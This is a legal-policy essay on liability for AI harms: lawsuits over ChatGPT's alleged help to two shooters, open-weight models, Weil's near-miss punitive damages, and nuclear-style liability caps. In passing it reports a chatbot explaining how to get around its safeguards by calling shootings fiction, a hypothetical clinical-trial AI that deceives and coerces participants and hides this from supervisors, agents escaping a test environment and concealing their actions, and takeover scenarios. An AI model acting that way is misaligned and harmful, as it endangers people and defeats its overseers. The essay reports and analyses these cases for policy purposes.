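Victims of two shootings have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the shooters. One of the shootings, at Florida State University, killed two people. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, on his weapon and on where and when he would find the most victims (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, alleges in her *Complaint* (2026) that anyone reading Ikner's conversations would have realised he was planning to hurt people. She says OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to stop helping and alert a human reviewer. She also argues in advance that Section 230 does not apply, because ChatGPT converses and reasons instead of passively storing what other people post.

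Joshi may have difficulty proving causation for some of her allegations. She says that ChatGPT explained how to use a shotgun, but also that the shotgun failed to fire and Ikner switched to a handgun. The shotgun advice may therefore have made no difference to her husband's death. Advice on the handgun, or on the time and place of the attack, would be easier to connect to his death.

Other victims have sued. A survivor filed a federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026, Sutton reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (2026). Elizabeth Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* and Madison Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* also name OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Florida's attorney general has brought a separate state suit that cites the shooting, according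 to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit'*.

OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss three of the private suits. It argues that it is not liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The first argument is stronger for facts found in any gun manual than for advice about when a building will be crowded. The judge in Garcia's case took a different view of whether a chatbot app is a product under Florida law, but her ruling does not bind this court.

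### The Tumbler Ridge suits

In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June, but she opened another, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Staff had discussed telling the police but decided against it, for which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised.

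The victims and their families sued in California, accusing OpenAI of negligence and aiding and abetting the shooter. Global News reported 37 claims in *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier blamed the newer suits on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province itself sued in October.

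OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). It also filed a motion arguing that it had no duty to alert the police. A less redacted version of the motion became public on December 7 (凤凰网, *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警*, 2026). OpenAI says it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. California courts have recognised that duty since *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* in 1976.

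This is a fairly strong defence to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because without a special relationship, the law rarely requires anyone to prevent another person's crime. But it is no defence to the claim that ChatGPT made the attack easier. According to CP24, Mother Jones reported that the chatbot had told Van Rootselaar how to evade its safeguards by describing shootings as fictional. The families in the airport case would sue over the model's help, so a ruling that OpenAI had no duty to warn would not defeat their claim.

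OpenAI also says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). A jury might see those refusals as evidence of OpenAI's care or as repeated signs that she was dangerous. The plaintiffs claim that updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier for her to get. OpenAI replies that she disliked the new version and that her use then fell by more than 90%. If her use did fall that much, the plaintiffs will find it harder to prove that ChatGPT contributed to the attack months later.

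In the latest ruling, on December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to seal all the chat logs quoted in the case. She found that the company had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, applies to ChatGPT. But she allowed the parties to redact practical guidance on making explosives or other weapons. Such redactions would be much more important in a bioweapon case, because the best evidence that a model helped the attacker might also help future attackers.

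### Open-weight models

The developer in the airport case could have monitored the attacker and closed his account. If the attacker had instead downloaded an open-weight model and run it on his own computer, the developer could have done neither. The attacker could also have retrained the model to remove its refusals, which Ramakrishnan says malicious users can do easily. The families would therefore have to focus on what the developer did before publishing the weights.

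A developer that tested its model only with the refusals intact would have a weak defence, because it should expect somebody to remove them. Before publishing two open-weight models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the larger one to be as capable as possible in dangerous biology. It reported that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. The same month, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere found that filtering dangerous biology out of the training data made a model much harder to retrain for harm. A court could reasonably ask why another developer had neither run such a test nor filtered its training data.

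Someone who removes the safeguards and shares the modified model could also be liable, but that person may be anonymous or have no money. A website that only hosts the files would have a stronger Section 230 defence than the developer, because someone else created the files. If a thief stole weights the developer had meant to keep private, the families would have to show that the developer's security was inadequate. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should take the risk of theft as seriously as the risks of deliberate release.

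Liability would probably make developers more reluctant to openly release models that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. For those models, the extra caution seems worth losing some of the benefits of open release. Ramakrishnan notes that open release can reduce the power of a few large companies and encourage other countries to adopt American technology, though it can also strengthen hostile governments. The argument that open release helps defenders more than attackers is less convincing for biology than for hacking, because a company can sometimes fix a software flaw within days, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute.

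The need to prove uplift also favors companies that release later. The first developer to release weights that help people make a virus could be liable for an attack. A rival that releases an equally capable model a month later can argue that attackers already had one. Companies might therefore wait for someone else to go first, which would delay dangerous releases. But once a developer beyond the reach of American courts releases such a model, the threat of liability would restrain the others much less.

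## Punitive damages after a near-miss

If a catastrophe would bankrupt a developer, the developer has too little reason to prevent it, whether victims sue for negligence or under strict liability. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposed making the developer pay earlier. If its model did limited harm through conduct that also risked an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to cover that risk. A risk is uninsurable if the harm would be too large for any insurer, company or court to ensure compensation.

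Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. Some of them fall seriously ill and sue. The developer got lucky, because a system with more ambitious goals might have hidden its behaviour until it could do far more damage. Weil supposes that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $2 billion. Split among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages, on top of $100,000 in compensation.

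### The formula

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages due to one claimant:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the claimant's punitive damages.
- N is the total uninsurable harm to be expected from the defendant's conduct, meaning the size of each possible catastrophe multiplied by its chance.
- CP is the claimant's compensatory damages.
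- CT is the total compensable harm to be expected from the same conduct.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the claimant's injury.
- EA is the average of that elasticity across all the compensable harms.

The elasticity measures how much precautions against the small harm also reduce the risk of the large one. It is 1 if precautions that halve the claimant's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%.

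Suppose the clinical trial system injures half its victims by deceiving them and half by misreading dosage labels, and both groups suffer equal harm. Precautions have an elasticity of 1 against deception and 0.25 against misread labels. The average is 0.625, so the deceived patients receive 80% of the punitive damages and the others 20%.

Because EP/EA is a ratio, it divides the punitive damages among claimants without reducing the total. If the system injured people only by misreading labels, every claimant's ratio would be 1, and the developer would owe the full amount for an accident with little connection to catastrophe. A court would therefore need a separate rule to decide which accidents qualify as near-misses.

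### A 400 to 1 award

Suppose a developer releases a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss is $1 billion. The model also has a 5% chance of causing a qualifying near-miss, with $50 million in compensatory damages. Because the developer pays punitive damages only if the near-miss happens, they must be $20 billion, or 400 times the compensatory damages, for the developer to expect to pay $1 billion in punitive damages.

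The formula gives the same answer if CT is the harm a court would have expected before the release. That is 5% of $50 million, or $2.5 million, and $1 billion multiplied by 50/2.5 is $20 billion. Weil defines CT this way, but he later describes estimating it as working out how much harm the system actually did. If CT is the actual $50 million, the award is only $1 billion and the developer's expected payment is $50 million for a $1 billion risk, so the first reading is the one that achieves his aim. His clinical trial figures have the same gap, since the developer would owe the $2 billion only if the trial went wrong.

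On that reading, the incentive can be strong. The developer in the earlier $10 trillion example turned down a $200 million precaution because it would save only $10 million in expected damages. If near-miss awards reflected the risk accurately, the same precaution would save $1 billion in expected damages, and the developer would buy it.

### Polinsky, Shavell and Hanson

The best-known economic argument for multiplying damages is in *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis*, a 1998 article by A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell. If a company pays for only one in four of the injuries it causes, ordinary damages make it bear a quarter of the harm. Courts can correct this by awarding four times the harm in the cases that succeed. If p is the chance that the company has to pay and H is the harm, the total award should be H/p, of which H is compensation and the rest is punitive.

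Weil applies the same reasoning to harm that no court could make a developer pay for. His version is harder to apply because the catastrophe he considers has not happened, whereas the injuries Polinsky and Shavell discuss have, even if nobody sued over them.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made a similar proposal for AI before Weil, in a blog post called *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI improves itself so quickly that it escapes its owners' control before they notice a problem or act on it. So many things have to go wrong for this to happen that Hanson thinks near-misses would be much more common than disasters. He would apply strict liability and set the damages, D, at

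D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers would choose M, which is above zero, and F, which is above one. N is not an expected loss, as it is in Weil's formula, but the number of these conditions that contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it was acting as an agent
- it had a wide scope of tasks
- it intentionally deceived people
- its owner monitored it negligently
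- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

If M is $10 million, F is 3 and the victims suffer $50 million of harm, the developer pays about $14.6 billion for an accident that meets five conditions and three times as much for one that meets six.

Weil told Filan that Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubts that the formula would do this, because several of the conditions are matters of degree, and he sees no good reason to weight them all equally. He would welcome a simple formula that approximated his own and that a legislature could write into a statute, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to design one.

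### Malice or recklessness

The usual requirement of malice or recklessness would rule out punitive damages after many near-misses. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. If the developer of the clinical trial system was merely careless, or was held strictly liable without having been careless, the patients would get only compensation.

Weil thinks state courts have the power to drop this requirement but doesn't expect them to. He told Filan that they did not follow Polinsky and Shavell, who are much more prestigious than he is. Many people also see punitive damages as condemning bad behaviour, so imposing them on a company that meant no harm seems unfair. When Filan asked about criminal law, Weil pointed out that attempted murder carries a longer sentence than assault even if the victim suffers the same injuries. The comparison is awkward for him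 because attempted murder requires an intent to kill.

### Constitutional limits

The Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment also limits the size of punitive awards. In *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996), a man who had bought a repainted car as new won $4,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court rejected the award and told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the claimant's actual or potential harm, and what civil penalties the law imposes for similar conduct.

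In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the Court struck down $145 million in punitive damages against an insurer whose customers had suffered $1 million of harm. It held that few awards would satisfy due process if the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages exceeded single digits. It added that the limit may be close to one to one when compensatory damages are substantial.

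In the 400 to 1 example, a ratio of nine would reduce the award from $20 billion to $450 million. The developer would then expect to pay $22.5 million in punitive damages for a $1 billion risk, or $2.5 million at a ratio of one.

Utah's highest court had justified the *State Farm* award with an argument much like Polinsky and Shavell's, citing testimony that the insurer's misconduct was so well hidden that the company would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Utah court's reasons for such a large award had no bearing on whether the amount was reasonable or proportionate to the harm. Polinsky himself had joined a brief asking for a reversal.

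*Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) is an even bigger problem for Weil. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked the jury to think about all the other smokers in Oregon. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. The jury may consider the danger to the public when judging how reprehensible the conduct was, but "potential harm" means harm the claimant might have suffered.

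Almost all of Weil's N is harm to people outside the case. The 100 clinical trial patients could argue that a catastrophe might have killed them too. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure US regulators use, their deaths would be a $1 billion loss. A 0.2% chance of that is an expected loss of $2 million, but the formula would give them $2 billion.

The patients could try to distinguish *Williams* by arguing that other smokers could bring their own suits, while nobody could enforce a judgment after an uninsurable catastrophe. But the Court also objected that the jury would have to speculate about how many absent victims there were and how badly they were hurt. A jury would have to speculate much more about a catastrophe that never happened. In a heading of his article on *Williams*, Colby (2008) asks whether the future holds "the end of law and economics".

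Courts have occasionally upheld high ratios of punitive to actual damages. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victims much more. Oregon's courts later reaffirmed the award to the smoker's widow, and the Supreme Court let it stand in 2009. Both cases involved deliberate dishonesty, so they give little support to someone suing an AI developer for carelessness.

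### What a statute could change

A state legislature could remove the malice requirement for AI cases and lift any state cap on punitive damages. It could also tell juries which formula to use.

Legislation could also close a gap in the law on death. Relatives can sue for what they lost when someone died, but in almost every state nobody can recover the value of the life to the person who died. Weil told Filan that, taken literally, this means a quick and painless human extinction would cause no damages. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $80 billion. Weil doubts that a court otherwise persuaded by his proposal would value that risk at zero, but a statute would settle the question.

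Neither a state nor Congress can override the Due Process Clause by statute. Weil suggests that legislation would at least warn developers what they might owe, which could satisfy much of the Court's concern in *Gore* about fair notice. That warning would not address the objection in *Williams* to punishing a company for harm to people outside the case. High civil penalties for creating a catastrophic risk would also help a court justify a larger award, because courts consider such penalties under *Gore*.

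Under *State Farm*, states have no legitimate interest in punishing unlawful acts committed elsewhere, which creates a further difficulty for state laws. An AI catastrophe could kill people worldwide, and the developer might have trained the model in a different state from the one where the near-miss happened. A federal statute would reduce this problem.

Congress or a state could replace punitive damages with a civil penalty that the government collects after a near-miss. The government can represent the public in a way that 100 patients can't, so *Williams* would be a weaker objection. A court would still have to decide whether a $20 billion penalty was an excessive fine under the Eighth Amendment.

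### Paying the award to society

If 500 people share a $20 billion award, each receives $40 million. That is hard to justify for moderate injuries, and it might tempt people to expose themselves to a dangerous system. To avoid such windfalls, *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (Sharkey, 2003) proposed a new category of damages. A jury would award compensation to the claimants and separate "societal damages" to compensate others whom the defendant had directly harmed. Eight states already had laws that sent part of each punitive award to a public fund. In 2002 Ohio's highest court did something similar without a statute, diverting $20 million of an award, less lawyers' fees, according to FindLaw.

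Sharkey read *State Farm* as mainly an objection to punishing conduct in other states, which left room for damages based on harm within one state. *Williams* made that reading less secure four years later, although she could still argue that societal damages compensate rather than punish. That argument is weaker for a near-miss, because Sharkey had in mind real and identifiable losses, and a catastrophe that didn't happen leaves nobody to compensate.

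Sharkey's idea of societal damages is more useful for deciding where the money should go. Weil would put part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, and Hanson later added that some of the money under his scheme should go to "a much more diffuse recipient". *Punitive Damages Transformed into Societal Damages* (Sharkey 2021) argues that treating punitive damages as societal damages could also affect whether companies can insure against such awards. California does not let insurers cover punitive damages, so the label could determine whether an insurer can pay instead of the developer.

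Most cases settle, and a public fund would encourage settlements far below what a court would award. If the fund were to receive 99% of a $20 billion award, the claimants would keep $200 million. Both they and the developer would be better off settling for $500 million. A legislature could prevent this by requiring the attorney general to approve settlements in near-miss cases.

### Whether juries could estimate the risk

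Weil's proposal requires estimating the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he suggests testing the model for particular routes to disaster. For each route, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the model was capable of taking it, and another would estimate the chance that it would do so if it could. Adding up the expected harm from these routes would give a minimum for N, since the tests would probably miss some routes.

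The estimate has to reflect what a reasonable developer would have believed when it trained or released the model. Weil writes that the near-miss can help experts choose which routes to examine but shouldn't change the probabilities they assign. He took a less strict position when speaking with Filan, saying that the way a system failed can reveal what its developer should have known. Jurors would find it hard to make these distinctions after weeks of evidence about a frightening accident.

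Weil also told Filan that juries needn't be precise, because developers respond to the damages they expect, and random errors should cancel out as long as juries aren't biased in one direction. But the errors cancel out only if the overestimates and underestimates are about equally large in dollars. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and half of juries overestimate it tenfold while the other half underestimate it tenfold. The average estimate is about 1 in 2,000, five times too high. Experts disagree about AI risk by at least this much, so developers could face far larger awards than Weil intends.

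An overestimate could make a developer abandon a useful model. But even a very rough estimate may be better than the current rule, under which the developer bears almost none of the risk of a catastrophe.

### Fewer warnings without less danger

Weil told Filan he worries that a developer might avoid punitive damages by training a model not to deceive people in clinical trials, without making it more honest elsewhere.

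His formula partly guards against this if CT is the expected harm. Suppose the developer in the 400 to 1 example cuts the chance of a near-miss from 5% to 1%, but the chance of catastrophe stays the same. The award for each near-miss rises from $20 billion to $100 billion, so the developer still expects to pay $1 billion. If CT were the actual harm, the award would stay at $1 billion and the expected payment would fall from $50 million to $10 million, so the developer would profit from hiding the danger. Even with CT as the expected harm, the formula fails if the developer eliminates near-misses completely.

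Near-miss awards would also give developers even more reason not to investigate, since one test result could add billions of dollars to what they owe. Weil's standard includes what a developer should have known, so ignorance wouldn't be a complete defence. But a claimant would find it much harder to prove what a test would have shown if the developer never ran it than to produce the results of one it did run.

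### Bankruptcy and catastrophes without warning

The rarer near-misses are, the larger the award for each one has to be, and eventually the developer can't pay it. A developer with $100 billion in assets can bear the full expected cost of a $1 billion risk only if the chance of a near-miss is at least 1%. If the chance is 0.5%, the award should be $200 billion, but the developer can pay only half of that, so it treats the $1 billion risk as a $500 million one.

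A smaller company reaches this limit sooner. A start-up with $5 billion could not pay the $20 billion award in the original example. Its expected loss would be $250 million, a quarter of what it should be. Without near-miss damages, it would expect to lose only $500,000 from the catastrophe, so the proposal greatly improves its incentives without fully correcting them.

Punitive damages can't deter a developer that expects no near-miss. Weil replied to Filan that the scheme can work without any near-misses, as long as developers think one is likely to come before a catastrophe. He thinks a capable system might try to take control and fail, or might pursue a narrow goal without caring whether anyone caught it. He would want other policies for any kinds of failure that come without warning.

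The 2026 disclosures of agents attacking outside systems suggest that near-misses involving loss of control are fairly common, which is reassuring for a regime that depends on them. The disclosures are less reassuring about a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to escape control, since it might not cause a near-miss first.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 would qualify

The attack on Hugging Face is the closest match so far to the kind of near-miss Weil's proposal covers. He described to Filan a failed takeover in which a system gathers resources by scamming people and perhaps seizes the server it runs on before anyone stops it. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, worked together and tried to hide their actions. Better isolation and monitoring would have helped against these agents and would also help against agents with more dangerous aims, so the elasticity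 should be high.

OpenAI could argue that its agents' only goal was to do well on a test. Weil accepts that a developer may not have risked a catastrophe if it was justifiably confident that its system had narrow goals. OpenAI would have trouble proving that it was justifiably confident, given how much the agents' behaviour surprised it.

Even under Weil's proposal, Hugging Face would first need a valid claim for compensatory damages, which is uncertain because its losses seem to have been financial. Under current law, it would also have to show recklessness or worse. Recklessness would be easier to show against the next developer that runs such a test without checking its isolation.

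Nobody could claim near-miss damages for the false tip that Anthropic's models sent to the police unless it caused an actual injury, such as a wrongful arrest.

The shootings at Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge caused much graver harm, but they fit the proposal less well. A system that detects someone planning a shooting would probably do little to stop a trained biologist from asking technical questions about a virus, so the elasticity is likely to be low. The proposal would better fit a case in which a poisoner got past a model's biological safeguards and killed three people, if the same weakness could have helped someone else start an epidemic.

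## Liability caps and channelling on the nuclear model

Weil's near-miss damages would make a developer pay before a catastrophe happens. Congress took a different approach to nuclear power in the 1950s, when it wanted private companies to build reactors but the companies feared that a single accident could ruin them. According to the Department of Energy (2021), the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 was meant to guarantee money for victims and to cap what the industry could owe. The Act was originally passed for ten years, but Congress has extended it five times, most recently to the end of 2065. Cristian Trout, who writes about insurance for AI, wants to adapt it for frontier developers.

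### How Price-Anderson works

The operator of a large American reactor must buy as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell, currently $500 million per site. A pool of insurance companies called American Nuclear Insurers writes all of these policies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1 million.

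If the damage exceeds $500 million, every operator in the country has to contribute, wherever the accident happened. Each owes an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this second layer comes to about $15 billion, though operators pay nothing toward it until after an accident. If a court finds that the money may run out, each operator also owes a surcharge of up to 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor.

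The industry's liability is capped at about $16.3 billion. If damages exceed the cap, Congress decides whether to provide more, but the act does not specify where the money would come from, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). In exchange for the cap, operators give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

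A $20 billion accident would use up both layers:

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| The site's own insurance | $0.50 billion |
| Payments from all operators (95 × $158 million) | $15.01 billion |
| Surcharge (95 × $7.9 million) | $0.75 billion |
| Left for Congress to decide | $3.74 billion |

Victims might wait a long time for the second layer, because no operator has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. The $158 million would take seven annual instalments, with a present value of about $132 million at a 5% discount rate.

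The company that caused the accident owes no more per reactor than any other operator. If it owned one reactor, it would pay about $166 million, or 0.8% of the $20 billion. It would also lose the reactor, which is probably a much stronger incentive to be careful.

In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people living near planned reactors argued that the Price-Anderson Act's cap on liability violated their right to due process. The Supreme Court upheld the cap, partly because victims got an assured fund and a promise that Congress would act if the fund ran out. A federal cap on AI liability would have a good chance of surviving the same challenge if it offered victims something similar.

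### Who can be sued

Most other countries with nuclear power follow a stricter version of channelling, the placing of all liability for an accident on one party. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, victims can generally sue only the operator of the plant, which lawyers call legal channelling. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes the money available under the Paris system as €700 million from the operator, €500 million from the country where the plant is and €300 million from the member countries jointly. Together, these amounts are roughly a tenth of the American total.

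The American version is economic channelling. Victims can sue anyone whose conduct contributed to the accident, but the operator's cover pays the award. Suppose a faulty valve causes a meltdown. Under the Paris Convention, the victims have no claim against the valve maker. In the United States, they can sue it and win, but the operator's insurance and the second layer still pay. The valve maker pays nothing in either case, but only the American victims can make it produce its records in court.

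Companies that could be sued dislike the American version, even though the operator's cover extends to them. In July 2026, Japanese lenders were hesitating over a $40 billion project to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama because they feared liability for a meltdown, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026). American officials had assured them they would owe nothing, but had not put the promise in legal terms.

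### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The largest test of Price-Anderson came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They also settled a class action over economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the insurance pools had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

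The quick payments to evacuees support the claim that a guaranteed fund serves victims better than ordinary litigation. But about 2,000 people sued, saying that radiation had made them ill, and the courts rejected their claims for lack of evidence. The accident used only about half of the $140 million of insurance then available. No American accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how well it would work.

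Japan sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability. The operator alone is liable, whether or not it was careless, but it needs only 120 billion yen of insurance or other security per site. After the tsunami of March 2011 caused radioactive releases from three reactors at Fukushima, the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), could not pay the claims. The government created a body to advance the money, took control of the company in 2012, and required other nuclear utilities to contribute. These contributions resemble the American second layer, but Japan designed them after the accident.

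Damages to the public from the Fukushima accident have passed $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion, a little over half as much. Earth Track, a critic of energy subsidies, puts the Japanese liabilities at more than 15 times the American pool. That comparison overstates the gap because it starts from the official estimate of cleanup costs, and Price-Anderson compensates the public but does not pay for cleaning up the plant itself.

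Unlimited liability did not make TEPCO careful enough. Its engineers calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres, but by 2011 it had not built defences against one that high. One company is weak evidence, but Shavell's model predicts this result, since TEPCO could not lose more than it owned. Victims got more than an American-style liability cap would have guaranteed, mainly because the Japanese state could not let the company fail.

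### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics say that Price-Anderson subsidises nuclear power, because operators would have to buy much more insurance if they were liable for the whole loss. Supporters reply that taxpayers have paid almost nothing for commercial reactor accidents. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a pro-nuclear post on the blog Atomic Insights, quotes the economist Geoffrey Rothwell's conclusion that there has been "no direct subsidy".

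That is true of payments so far, but a government that promised to cover a driver's worst accidents would be giving him something valuable even if he never crashed. The promise to nuclear operators is vaguer, since Congress has not committed to any amount. If Congress paid nothing, the victims would bear the costs that the operator was excused from paying.

Estimates of what the cap is worth vary enormously:

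- Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy To Nuclear Power Through Price‐Anderson Liability Limit*, put it at $22 million per reactor a year, a figure that later economists cut about tenfold, according to Daily Kos.
- The US Energy Information Administration arrived at about $30 million per reactor a year in 1991 dollars, according to Grist.
- The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) estimated only about $600,000.

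The differences come mostly from guesses about how often a very rare accident will happen and how much damage it will do. The blog Nuclear Green (2009) quotes the budget office as expecting a $500 billion accident three times in 100 million years. That works out at $15,000 a year. A yearly cost of $600,000 would require such an accident about once in 830,000 years, so either the study or the blog has a number wrong.

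Part of the supposed subsidy would exist even without the Price-Anderson Act. A utility with $5 billion in assets can't pay for a $90 billion accident whatever the law requires, so it would have no reason to buy $90 billion of insurance voluntarily. The cap is therefore worth less to the utility than the full price of that insurance, and in return the utility has to help pay for other companies' accidents.

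Heyes (2002), in *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson*, argues that private investors generally choose well between technologies if they face the full consequences. Applied to AI, this is an argument against capping liability only for frontier models, because the cap would give investors an extra reason to prefer them to narrower systems that might do the same job with less risk.

### Whether shared payments made operators police one another

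Sharing the cost of accidents might also give each operator a reason to watch the others. A proposal for "shared residual liability" rests on a similar idea (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). If a frontier developer could not pay in full for a catastrophe, its rivals would have to cover the rest, so they would have a reason to stop it from taking excessive risks.

The nuclear record offers little support for this. Congress added the shared layer in 1975, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that operators did not set up an effective self-regulatory body until after Three Mile Island. The accident frightened them because the public blamed the whole industry. They then created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades their performance. Companies must belong to the institute to buy insurance from the industry's mutual insurer, which is owned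 by its policyholders, and the institute's inspections affect their premiums.

The institute has real power. It once got two top executives removed by telling their company's board and the federal regulator about warnings the executives had ignored. Trout also credits the regulator, which can revoke a licence if pressure from other companies fails.

However, the evidence against shared liability is weaker than it looks, because in the 1970s an operator could owe at most $5 million per reactor for another operator's accident. AI companies that stood to lose billions might watch their rivals much more closely.

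Making companies liable for one another's mistakes can encourage better safety, but it might also lead them to help their rivals hide embarrassing facts. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, evidence of poor practices at both companies began to emerge. Trout reports that other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they did.

### Trout's proposal for AI

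*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes that frontier developers, like nuclear operators, bear strict, limited and exclusive liability for what Trout calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define these events by the amount of damage, the way the model failed, the type of threat or the target, such as critical infrastructure. Ordinary tort law would still cover everyday accidents.

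Strict liability would remove most defences based on the developer's care or the victim's conduct. The developer could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or had failed to limit their losses.

Limited liability would cap what a developer pays. Trout suggests a cap of about $200 billion, well above what he expects most developers could pay. He would also require insurance, so that a developer with few assets would still pay for the risk through its premiums. He argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that a much higher cap would make developers reduce their activity without making them more careful.

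Exclusive liability would leave the developer as the only defendant. Insurers like this because, without it, one accident produces claims against several companies, all of which the same insurer may have covered. Victims would also avoid a long dispute over which company was to blame.

Legal channelling would give other companies less reason to be careful. Suppose a power company connects a model to its control room against the developer's advice, and the model blacks out a region for a month. The victims could sue only the developer. The developer could require the power company by contract to reimburse it, but it would have no contract with someone who had downloaded its weights. Economic channelling would at least let victims sue the power company, although the developer's cover would still pay.

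Nuclear law places liability on the company that runs the reactor and spares the one that designed it, but Trout would place it on the company that designed the AI model. He argues that users have less control as models become more autonomous, and that developers know more about the risks. This works well when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because designer and operator are then the same company. An open-weight developer is more like a reactor designer, because others can run the model and modify it however they like.

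### How far models resemble reactors

The United States has 94 licensed reactors at 54 sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), and they all use ordinary water as a coolant, so engineers can apply lessons from one plant to many others. But a frontier AI developer may replace its best model several times a year, so an inspection can be out of date before the next insurance premium is due.

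Frontier AI also has far fewer companies to share the cost. If five developers had to raise the $15 billion in the nuclear industry's second layer, each would owe $3 billion. If they had to raise $200 billion, each would owe $40 billion, and the one that caused the disaster might already be bankrupt.

A fixed threshold can miss new designs. Under Price-Anderson, reactors below 100 megawatts do not contribute to the second layer, so a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would need no more than $74 million of insurance, even though together they could produce 462 megawatts. The computing thresholds in some AI liability bills have the same weakness.

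Nuclear risk is easier to estimate than AI risk, but it was also very uncertain at first. Trout cites a 1981 study which inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate. This is some evidence that insurers could price AI risk, but they were estimating damage to a reactor core, which is much more common than a disaster outside the plant.

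Reddy points out that there is no historical rate of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk. He adds that harm is easier to trace to a reactor failure than to a model whose answers contribute to a biological attack through several steps. The failed illness claims after Three Mile Island show that causation can be difficult to prove in nuclear cases too. But investigators there knew which reactor had leaked, whereas those studying an epidemic might never identify the model that contributed to it.

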